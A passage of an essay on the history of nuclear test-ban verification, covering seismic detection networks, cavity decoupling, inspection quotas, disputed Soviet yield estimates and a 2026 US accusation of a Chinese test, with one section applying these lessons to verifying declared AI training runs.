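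The Western delegation asked two young physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, for an alternative. Brown and Latter required a clear first motion at five posts and a 90% success rate for explosions of 1 kiloton. This would have needed about 650 posts, far more than Moscow would accept. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, then proposed a compromise that used the same type of analysis but aimed for a 90% success rate at 5 kilotons. It would have needed 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships.

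The network thus shrank by three quarters because the experts had changed the yield at which it had to work well, not because anyone had discovered anything new about seismic waves. The American scientists' instructions gave them no guidance on that yield. James Fisk, who chaired their delegation, spent several days trying and failing to find out whether Washington considered the 5-kiloton network an acceptable risk. The two sides agreed on that network anyway, and it remained the basis of negotiations for three years.

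The West suggested the 5-kiloton standard. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA released in 1993, Scoville recalled that the Soviet delegates had pressed for a network that worked down to 1 kiloton. He reasoned that a government planning to cheat would have welcomed the weaker standard at once, so Moscow probably did not then intend to test in secret. This is some evidence of good faith, but Fedorov's own design could not have met the 1-kiloton standard.

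Neither delegation revealed what its country's intelligence services could detect. Fedorov came close when he announced that the Soviet Union had detected 32 explosions in the latest American test series in the Pacific, of which the United States had acknowledged 14. The Americans had attempted 32 tests, but two had failed, so Soviet intelligence had evidently not got the number by detecting explosions. It may have come from listening to radio traffic from American ships. A country violating a ban would have had to evade that kind of surveillance as well as the seismometers, but the experts could not include it in their estimates.

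### What the October tests changed

In October 1958, just before a testing moratorium began, the United States carried out a series of explosions in Nevada called Hardtack II. Only two of the underground explosions, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, produced enough seismic data to evaluate the Geneva network. American seismologists concluded from the series that they had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, because the seven best stations near it had recorded unusually strong signals. They lowered their estimate from 4.25 to 4.06.

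The uncertainty in each figure was 0.4, about twice the size of the correction. But small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so if explosions had lower magnitudes than the experts had thought, many more earthquakes would resemble them. The first motions had also proved harder to read. In January 1959 the American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the network's 90% success rate applied at about 20 kilotons rather than 5.

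The Berkner Panel estimated how many earthquakes on land would remain unidentified each year, worldwide:

| Estimate | Equivalent to 5 kilotons or more | 10 kilotons or more | 20 kilotons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, August 1958 | 20 to 100 | | |
| The same network after Hardtack II, January 1959 | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| With improvements that existing technology allowed, April 1959 | 300 | 40 | 15 |

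The panel's improvements would have reduced the number at 5 kilotons fivefold, while raising the standard from 5 kilotons to 20 would have reduced it 25-fold without new instruments. The larger reduction made a ban on underground tests above a threshold attractive to American officials, although it would have left weapons designers free to test anything smaller.

### Two formulas for the same explosions

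Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the Hardtack II data. In November 1959 they agreed to a second meeting of scientists, Technical Working Group 2. Barth, who studied its transcripts, describes long disputes over whether the American seismometers matched those specified in 1958. The more consequential dispute was over how an explosion's magnitude, M, depends on its yield, Y, in kilotons. The American delegation proposed

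$$M = 3.65 + \log_{10} Y$$

and the Soviet delegation proposed

$$M = 4.2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10} Y$$

The table compares the magnitudes these formulas predict with those from the later formulas for Nevada and East Kazakhstan. The comparison is approximate because seismologists did not measure magnitude consistently in 1959.

| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, later formula | East Kazakhstan, later formula |
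|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The two delegations nearly agreed on the strength of the signal from a 20-kiloton explosion, close to the yield of Blanca. They disagreed most at 1 kiloton, where the data were poorest. The later figure for 1 kiloton in Nevada is almost exactly halfway between theirs. In East Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union went on to do most of its underground testing, explosions produced stronger signals than either formula predicts. Detection there was therefore easier than even the Soviet scientists had estimated, although the Americans had accused them of making it look too easy.

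At 1 kiloton the formulas differ by 0.55 of a magnitude unit. To see what that meant for a treaty, one needs to know how quickly earthquakes become more common as magnitude falls. In the early estimates for the Soviet Union, earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 were six times as common as those above 4.75. At that rate, a difference of 0.55 changes the count by a factor of

$$6^{\,0.55/0.75} \approx 3.7$$

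Dividing the American count of 25,000 earthquakes a year above the 1-kiloton level by 3.7 gives about 6,700, close to the first Soviet figure of 7,400. The formulas can therefore account for most of the initial gap, but not for the reduction to 3,000 in the final Soviet report. Some of that reduction may have come from a dispute over how to measure magnitude. Seismologists had three scales that gave slightly different readings, and the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko hinted that the Americans had chosen theirs to get low ones.

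The formulas differed largely because the delegations had selected different data. For Blanca, the Americans calculated an average magnitude of 4.8 and the Soviets 5.1. Riznichenko left out every station between 1,100 and 2,500 km away, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves, and two stations in southern California whose readings were far below the rest. Romney, the Air Force seismologist, and the mathematician John Tukey insisted on using all the readings.

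Riznichenko had a physical reason to exclude the distant stations, and it would have applied to any explosion. Richards and Zavales count this among the more substantive Soviet criticisms, along with the fact that fewer than thirty stations were calibrated well enough to measure magnitude. Leaving out two stations because they read low is harder to defend, since that raises the average whether or not the true value is higher.

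Barth found that every scientist's technical position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. But their instructions did not tell them to emphasise technical disagreements, and he found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments. Fedorov complained that the dispute over magnitudes was "boiling down to horse-trading". The group could not agree on a joint statement and returned the question to the diplomats.

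### Romney's estimate and what was wrong with it

Romney warned in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide could be mistaken for nuclear explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China, where the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to three estimates, all of which made monitoring look harder than it was.

Romney thought that about 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occurred worldwide each year, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He also underestimated the sensitivity of the Geneva network by at least one magnitude unit. The formula he apparently used gives a 5-kiloton explosion a magnitude of about 4.4, but an explosion of that size in East Kazakhstan has a magnitude of nearly 5.

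By a rough calculation, correcting these errors would reduce Romney's 100 to 500 confusable events to between about 10 and 45. The modern earthquake count lowers the number by a factor of 2.7, and the higher magnitude in East Kazakhstan lowers it by another factor of about four. Most of the remaining reduction had to come from better identification, above all from comparing surface waves with body waves.

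Romney had very few explosions to work from, and a cautious expert might have chosen each of his figures. But the caution compounds when such estimates are multiplied together, and a government that receives only the final number cannot see how much caution went into it.

### The theory of the big hole

Decoupling was harder for supporters of a ban to answer, because it concerned deliberate evasion. Edward Teller, by then director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had compared test bans to Prohibition and expected evaders to outwit the enforcers. After the 1958 conference he asked scientists at Livermore and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, to look for ways around the proposed network. They considered exploding a bomb inside a porous shell, or in a container that would expand like a lung. In January 1959 they took a simpler idea to Eisenhower's science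 advisers, which was to explode the bomb in a very large cavity.

Hans Bethe had told the Conference of Experts that a cavity would not muffle an explosion. Albert Latter of RAND found that Bethe's calculations were correct but did not apply if the cavity was big enough. When a bomb goes off in a tightly packed hole, it crushes the surrounding rock and permanently deforms it, which sends out strong waves. In a cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it pushes on the walls. The average pressure is roughly proportional to the yield divided by the volume:

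$$P \propto \frac{Y}{V}$$

If the cavity is large enough, the pressure stays within what the rock can bear without permanent damage. The walls flex and spring back, and much less energy goes into seismic waves. Latter calculated that the signal could be up to 300 times weaker, a reduction of about 2.5 units of magnitude. An explosion of 300 kilotons, twenty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, might then look like one of 1 kiloton. Large tests are harder to hide because a bomb with ten times the yield needs a cavity with ten times the volume.

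Bethe supported a test ban but accepted the theory, and he and Latter presented it to Technical Working Group 2. He later wrote that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned", since the Americans were implying that Moscow would cheat on an enormous scale. One Soviet seismologist answered that a cavity would make almost no difference, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help achieve a test ban or to prevent one. After several meetings the Soviet delegation conceded that the theory was valid but said that nobody had shown it could work in practice.

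Experiments supported the principle but not the full factor of 300. The Berkner Panel had already guessed that a cavity would probably reduce an explosion's apparent yield only about tenfold. In 1960 American researchers on Project Cowboy set off chemical explosives in cavities and measured a factor below 300. The first nuclear test of the theory was in Mississippi, where the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton device, Salmon, in a salt dome in 1964 and a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, in the resulting cavity in 1966. Sterling's signal was about 70 times weaker than a tightly packed explosion of the same yield would have produced. This reduction of almost two units of magnitude was still enough to hide a small test from a distant network.

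The practical obstacle to decoupling is making the cavity. Engineers could dissolve one in a salt dome with water, but a cheating state would also have to dispose of the salt without anyone noticing. American researchers, who did not need to work in secret, planned a cavity for an explosion of just 100 tons. They expected it to take a year to build and cost $3.2 million, but they had spent more than that before construction began. Richards and Zavales conclude that decoupling is much less practical than people thought in 1963. In March of that year, Romney was still telling Congress that decoupling could weaken seismic signals by a factor of 200.

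Daley points out that opponents of a ban could assume the conditions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters could stress how hard it would be to dig a cavity. The American government did not release Latter's paper until December 1959, so for most of that year critics worried about cavities had to base their public case on the Hardtack II data instead. Jacobson and Stein think this secrecy harmed the public debate.

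### From twenty inspections a year to seven

Both sides accepted in 1958 that seismometers would leave some events unexplained and that inspectors might have to visit the sites. According to Scoville, inspectors would search the area for recent mine shafts, excavations, instruments or signs of heavy transport. If they became very suspicious, they might drill many hundreds of feet to find radioactive rock. In February 1960 the Soviet Union proposed to allow inspections only where seismologists had located an event to within 200 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of 8 km. When the United States later exploded Gnome, the estimated location was so inaccurate that the real site lay outside the area inspectors could have searched.

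Western governments at first wanted technical rules to trigger inspections automatically, while the Soviet government wanted to settle the number of inspections politically. In February 1960 the United States accepted a fixed quota as part of a proposed treaty that would have banned underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which American officials thought corresponded to about 20 kilotons. They proposed to inspect 30% of unidentified events above the threshold, which they expected to mean about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government accepted the threshold the following month, on condition that nobody tested below it either, but did not say how many inspections it would allow.

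| Date | American position, inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| 1961 | 20, then 12 to 20 | 3, until the government withdrew the offer in November |
| August 1962 | Fewer than 12 | None |
| November and December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

Vela's results explain part of the change in the American position, but the proposed treaty also changed. In 1961 American officials usually assumed that 60 to 100 Soviet events a year above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified, so 20 inspections would have covered between a fifth and a third of them. Vela reduced that estimate to 10 to 15, and 12 to 20 inspections would have covered nearly all of those. But by then the United States had dropped the magnitude threshold so that the treaty would ban every underground test. With smaller events included,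 American officials expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year.

If inspectors had chosen among the unidentified events at random, seven visits would have given them a 9 to 14% chance of reaching the site of any one secret test, and three visits a 4 to 6% chance. The real odds would have been better, because most unidentified events were likely to occur around the earthquake-prone Kamchatka peninsula, and inspectors could have concentrated on events in regions with fewer earthquakes. But no such calculation shows that seven visits would be enough and three too few.

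The two governments also misunderstood each other's offers. In October 1962 President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told Fedorov privately that if the Soviet Union accepted a small number of inspections, the United States could probably lower its demand. Around the same time Arthur Dean, the American ambassador to the talks, met a Soviet deputy foreign minister and, by his own account, mentioned eight to ten inspections. But Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy in December that Dean had said two to four would be enough. Khrushchev later said he had persuaded his Council of Ministers to offer three because he believed this would secure a treaty. When Kennedy replied that the figure was eight to ten, Khrushchev may well have thought the Americans had increased their demand.

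Moscow resisted a larger number of inspections mainly because it feared spying. SIPRI shows that this fear had some basis, using the example of Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" proposal to let each country photograph the other from the air. The United States already had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information about where many of the targets were. The flights could have reassured both governments and also supplied that information. For test-ban inspections, Khrushchev wanted inspectors to travel in Soviet aircraft with Soviet crews and screened windows, and without cameras. Kennedy accepted the need for reasonable precautions and pledged not to use inspections to gather other intelligence.

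Both governments also considered sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which could record inside the Soviet Union with few foreigners present. The Americans asked for seven stations and the Soviets offered three, which happened to be the same numbers as in the dispute over inspections. Washington still wanted inspections because the stations could not prove what an unidentified event had been. *Arms Control and Verification* (Chayes, 2021) connects the deadlock with the failure of negotiations over how to verify limits on chemical and biological weapons.

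American officials also had to decide how much a missed test would matter. In 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, estimated that the proposed system could detect explosions down to about 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff and 10 to 20 in alluvium. Nitze said that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapon design with tests below those limits. A senator who accepted this would have had little reason to care whether the quota was three inspections or seven. Richards and Zavales doubt that a comprehensive treaty could have won enough votes in the Senate even if the two governments had agreed on a number. Kennedy therefore had to find a verification standard that both Moscow and two thirds of the Senate would accept.

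### The same question about AI training

Daley applies the problem to an imagined agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every AI training run above a set amount of computation. Negotiators would have to decide the smallest undeclared run that monitors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to detect it, and how quickly. They would also have to decide when smaller runs at different companies or in different countries count as parts of one large run.

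Prompt detection matters more for AI training runs than it did for nuclear tests. A government that learned of a secret explosion a month late could often still respond before the other side deployed weapons based on it. If monitors discover a training run after it has finished, the developer may already have copied the model. Daley says such a discovery provides information but not a warning.

Suppose that monitors have a 10% chance each week of noticing an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips. Over a run of 100 days, or about 14 weeks, their chance of noticing it is

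$$1 - 0.9^{14} \approx 77\%$$

A developer with twice as many chips could finish the run in seven weeks, and the chance of detection would fall to 52% unless the larger cluster was easier to notice. It probably would be, but nobody has measured by how much. A treaty that specified only the size of the run and the probability of detection would therefore leave out the run's duration, which the developer could control.

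A low probability of detection is also harder to justify for AI. A 30% chance of detection per test might deter a weapons designer who needs ten tests, because the risk accumulates, but an AI developer might need only one successful run. Negotiators could reasonably demand a higher probability of detection per run than per nuclear test, which would probably require more access to the other side's data centres.

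Daley expects opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable way of hiding a run as proof that verification is impossible, much as opponents of the test ban used decoupling. He recommends that independent teams test evasion methods under assumptions both sides have accepted in advance, and report how uncertain their results are. The first nuclear test of decoupling in a cavity came seven years after Latter presented the theory and three years after negotiators gave up on banning underground tests.

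## When measurement error was read as cheating

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so the argument over verification shifted from whether an explosion had happened to how large it was. Stations around the world easily detect and identify an underground explosion of that size, but it is much harder to tell from abroad whether the yield was 140 kilotons or 180. From 1981 to 1990 the United States government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, largely because American analysts were converting seismic magnitude into yield with a formula that did not suit Soviet rock.

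Ease of measurement was not the reason for the 150-kiloton limit. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, report that the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow, and his secretary of defense insisted overnight on 150. Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year. Diplomats called this the "whoops" clause. Van der Vink and Paine are severe critics of the Reagan administration, and both worked for organisations that arranged to put seismometers in the Soviet Union.

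### Why explosions in Nevada look small

To find an explosion's body-wave magnitude, an analyst measures the height A of the P-wave in its first few seconds and the time T that one oscillation takes:

$$m_b = \log_{10}\frac{A}{T} + C$$

C corrects for the distance to the station, and the analyst averages the result over many stations. The United States based its formula for converting magnitude into yield on its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Both sites lie above unusually hot mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust, and hot rock absorbs more of a P-wave's energy. The mantle under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in East Kazakhstan, absorbs much less. A Soviet bomb therefore produced larger waves at distant stations than an American bomb of the same yield.

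Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the same formulas for the two sites as Richards and Zavales. For a Soviet test exactly at the limit, the Semipalatinsk formula gives a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ 150, or about 6.08. An analyst who puts that magnitude into the Nevada formula gets

$$\log_{10}Y = \frac{6.08 - 3.92}{0.81} \approx 2.67, \qquad Y \approx 470 \text{ kilotons}$$

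A legal test therefore appears to have three times the permitted yield. The exact constants matter little, since a slightly different pair of formulas that the National Academies quote would give about 420 kilotons. The US government kept the constants it used secret, so these figures show the size of the problem but do not reproduce the official estimates.

More stations would not have helped. Averaging across stations reduces random errors, which differ from one station to the next. But all the waves from a test leave through the same rock beneath it, so the error this causes is systematic and remains in the average. Seismologists correct for it by calibration, which means measuring how strong a signal an explosion of known yield produces at that site.

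American officials had early evidence that the Nevada formula could overestimate yields at other sites. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, where the mantle is cooler than Nevada's. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### Half a correction

To allow calibration, the treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields and related data of two tests for each geologically distinct test area, but only on ratification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a comprehensive ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions that ruled one out. President Reagan wanted new verification terms before ratification. The exchange took place in June 1988, more than twelve years after the two countries began to observe the treaty's limit.

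In the meantime, American analysts had to estimate the correction. As soon as the limit applied, in April 1976, the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the claims. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre had to correct its estimates for the difference between the sites. But the panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

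Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the correction as 0.2 of a magnitude unit, when the evidence available in 1977 already pointed to at least 0.40. (Evernden had written a report for the arms control agency that year setting out that evidence.) With the published formulas, one can calculate what a correction of 0.2 would do:

| True yield at Semipalatinsk | Magnitude (mb) | Yield by the Nevada formula | The same after subtracting 0.2 from mb |
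|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kilotons | 5.72 | 170 | 96 |
| 100 kilotons | 5.95 | 320 | 180 |
| 150 kilotons | 6.08 | 470 | 265 |

Even with the correction, any Soviet test above about 80 kilotons would have appeared to break the treaty. The panel's caution in 1977 made legal tests look like violations, whereas Romney's overcautious estimates in 1959 had made secret tests look easy to hide.

Several other kinds of evidence showed that 0.2 was too small. Hot mantle barely affects the slow surface waves that give Ms, so one formula relating Ms to yield works for hard rock anywhere. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests both ways. The uncorrected P-waves gave yields three to four times as high as the surface waves did. The two methods agreed only with a correction of about 0.35 for the Soviet Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. Hot rock slows P-waves as well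 as weakening them. Soviet bulletins had for decades published when earthquake waves reached a station at Semipalatinsk, and those times also implied a correction of about 0.45.

Intelligence on Soviet missiles provided an independent check on the seismic estimates. Before the limit took effect, the Soviet Union had carried out five large Arctic tests of nearly equal magnitude. A correction of 0.2 put their yields at 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead. A correction of 0.35 put them at 400 to 500 kilotons, within the CIA's estimate of 300 to 600 kilotons for the warheads Moscow was then deploying.

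Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest Soviet tests after 1978 had calculated yields averaging about 175 kilotons, all of them above the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh accepted that the tests might have been slightly too large, but expected some detail of the local rock or of the formula to explain the excess. They also saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The Office of Technology Assessment found that all the Soviet results fell within the scatter expected if every test had been legal. Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told Congress in 1985 that there was no evidence of cheating. His opinion carries some weight because his laboratory designed nuclear weapons and had no interest in playing down a Soviet violation.

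Few people could check the official estimates. Lynn Sykes, the Columbia University seismologist, joined the American team negotiating the 1974 treaty. He recalls in Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* that two people then controlled nearly all the information on converting seismic measurements into Soviet yields. He thought both were determined to prevent a comprehensive ban.

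### What a factor of two means

Officials also misdescribed the random error. They said that American yield estimates were accurate to within a "factor of two". This means that if a test's true yield is 150 kilotons, 95% of measurements will fall between 75 kilotons (half the true yield) and 300 (double it). More than half will fall between 118 and 190, and only one in 40 will reach 300 or more.

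Defense Department witnesses told Congress in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75. That is roughly right for the range as a whole. But the witnesses then argued that the Soviet Union could not be prevented from occasionally testing at 300 to 450 kilotons, as though every yield in the range were equally likely to pass as compliant. A 300-kiloton test has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and on the same assumptions a 450-kiloton test has about one chance in a thousand.

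A country that cheats also cannot control whether the error makes a test look smaller or larger. A 200-kiloton test would pass as legal about one time in five, but it could just as easily be measured at 250 or more. If a designer needed five tests at 200 kilotons and the errors were independent, the chance that all five would look legal is about one in 2,500. The systematic error would not have helped either, because it made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The Soviet government knew its own yields and could have worked out the bias from the American protests.

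The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this uncertainty acceptable. They reasoned that a sustained programme of oversized tests would be detected and that a violator would gain little from a single one. The uncertainty they accepted was somewhat larger than the one Reagan's officials later called inadequate. In 1974 the factor of two described the range that contained 90% of measurements, but by the 1980s seismologists used it for the range that contained 95%. Van der Vink and Paine calculate that the older figure corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 by the newer convention.

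Seismologists could already do better than a factor of two by combining different waves from the same test. If Z methods have independent errors and each is accurate to within a factor K, the combined factor F is

$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

Combining two methods that are each accurate to within a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The government never formally adopted combined measurements, so it kept quoting the figure for P-waves alone.

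### The administration's case and a cable down a hole

Reagan's officials had a serious argument. The United States had not calibrated any Soviet test site, so it had to estimate Soviet yields from its experience with explosions in other kinds of rock. Robert Barker, who led the American negotiators, told the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory. He also thought a breach would matter more than in 1974, because Soviet missile warheads had become smaller. Most were now around 500 kilotons, so a test at 300 to 450 kilotons would be militarily useful. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* had argued in 1982 that the ground between a test and a distant station can substantially distort the signal. Several senators also doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough.

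Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, spoke of "significant evidence" that the Soviet Union had exceeded 150 kilotons. According to *Seismology, Schmeizology* (2007), an Arms Control Wonk blog post scornful of the claim, two seismologists were willing to support him. In June 1988 William Burns, who directed the arms control agency, told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". Burns treated the inability to verify compliance as evidence of a breach, when it was a reason to withhold judgement.

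The administration proposed to replace distant seismometers with CORRTEX, which measures yield at the test site. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder at the surface tracks the cable's remaining length over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives the shock wave outward faster, so analysts can calculate the yield from the wave's speed and the properties of the rock. In 1986, after four trials in Nevada, the administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for tests above 50 kilotons in rock of a kind familiar to Americans.

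Like seismology, CORRTEX infers yield from the movement of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. It requires precise information about the hole. At around 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which part of the recording the analyst uses. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, data from a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave yields from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110, while a window of 3.7 milliseconds gave 45 to 75, averaging 60. The analysts knew from earlier tests in similar rock to prefer the shorter window, so CORRTEX needed calibration just as seismology did.

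The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismology. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it. New data soon supported the study. A Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests, and for four of them an array in Norway had recorded a strong wave that travels through the Earth's crust. All four measurements agreed with the published yields to within a factor of 1.3, although the array was thousands of kilometres away.

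Another limitation of CORRTEX is that it works only when the host country announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it could not help to police a comprehensive ban. Critics thought this was part of its appeal to the administration. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior post in the Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as "virtues" because time spent on it would slow the movement towards a ban. His account is better evidence of motive than the critics' suspicions, since he had worked on nuclear policy inside the administration, but it does not show that Barker's technical doubts were insincere.

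### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1988 the two governments agreed to try both methods together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own site while scientists from the other measured it. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the American test.

CORRTEX measured that test at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, according to press reports at the time. The State Department said the explosion complied with the treaty, and the American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said its yield was clearly below the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument the Americans had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

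Robinson's position was reasonable. With an error factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield of about 125. Any country that tests close to a limit will sometimes produce readings above it. The United States had been unwilling to interpret Soviet readings the same way.

The experiment also gave each side yields from the other's test site. The Soviet Union supplied data on the joint test and five past ones, but the US government would not publish the data, even though a Soviet official said his government had no objection. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the American environmental group where Paine worked, joined a lawsuit to obtain the data. A court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union dissolved. Outside seismologists therefore could not use the data to check the official correction.

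In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped reporting "likely" violations and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty that September, with new, much longer verification terms that included on-site measurement.

### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

By then, private scientists had begun to collect the data that Barker said was missing. In May 1986 NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. A group from the University of California at San Diego worked on the project. The Soviet Union was observing a nuclear testing moratorium until February 1987, so at first the seismologists had no Soviet explosions to record. They could still record waves from distant earthquakes and directly measure how well the local rock transmitted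 them compared with the rock in Nevada.

In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three chemical explosions of known size in Kazakhstan. Two 9-ton charges produced magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1. A 20-ton charge produced only 2.7, because it blew out through the surface and a poorly contained explosion passes less of its energy into the rock.

In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work with 12 stations in the Soviet Union. Moscow seemed willing, but the White House rejected the idea. In June 1988 the administration told a House committee that such stations "would serve no practical purpose" for checking CORRTEX, and in the same answer complained that the data on seismology's accuracy were inadequate. Barker was right that the Soviet sites lacked calibration, but his government was turning down opportunities to calibrate them, which is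 the strongest part of the case against the administration.

IRIS, an American university consortium, reached its own agreement with the Soviet Academy in 1988, alongside the U.S. Geological Survey. By the early 1990s they had 11 stations running in the former Soviet Union and were installing more. The earlier private agreement for three temporary stations had shown what Moscow would accept, while the two governments were still arguing about it.

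### The allegation about June 2020

On 6 February 2026 the United States made another accusation based on a seismic signal, this time a very small one. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had tested a nuclear device on 22 June 2020 and hidden the test by decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the 1996 treaty. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

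Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, answered the same day that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, released a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why he had not mentioned them before. The two statements are compatible, because Floyd still did not say the events resembled a test. He said they fell far below the network's threshold of about 500 tonnes of TNT, and that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

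Only one station in the network, in Kazakhstan, recorded the events, so their positions are also uncertain. Floyd published two sets of coordinates, which are about 60 km apart and both more than 100 km from China's test site at Lop Nur. The Norwegian institute NORSAR saw strong P-waves and weak S-waves, as an explosion might produce. Don Leet called this pattern the "lonesome P", and it is no more conclusive now than it was in the 1950s. NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can look similar at a single station and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

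The Semipalatinsk formula, extrapolated far below the yields it was fitted to, gives about 5 tons for a magnitude of 2.75. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. Decoupling could make a larger bomb look that small. The Sterling test in salt reduced the signal by a factor of about 70, but Liang cites a National Academy of Sciences estimate of only 20 to 40 for hard rock such as the granite where China used to test. Multiplying NORSAR's range by 20 to 40 gives a true yield between 60 and 600 tons, so DiNanno's claim that China was preparing tests of hundreds of tons is physically possible. But the calculation assumes that the event was a decoupled explosion, and the same assumption would make any unexplained small earthquake near a test site look like a possible bomb test.

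Evidence from other sources has not settled the matter. No government has announced detecting radioactive material from the event. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of one tunnel area from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and found no significant change. They note that a test could have occurred elsewhere on the site, and that American intelligence services have sources they have not published. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a US think tank that takes covert testing seriously, quotes a 2020 State Department report that China had often blocked data from its monitoring stations, for up to a year at a time. Missing data is a good reason for suspicion, but like the uncertainty Burns described in 1988, it does not show that a test took place.

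On 30 September 2026, almost eight months after the accusation, the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. Officials said the data would help validate their models and refine their detection algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). American scientists had run similar experiments between 2021 and 2023, and Rodgers and Bermudez think those experiments may explain why DiNanno spoke so confidently. If so, publishing their results would let other seismologists test his claim.

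*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that Washington was also pressing Beijing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Scientific cooperation of the kind that began in Kazakhstan in 1986 looks less likely. *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026) reports that China had been holding Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground tests, since November 2024. His supporters say he faces spying charges.

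### Calibrate first

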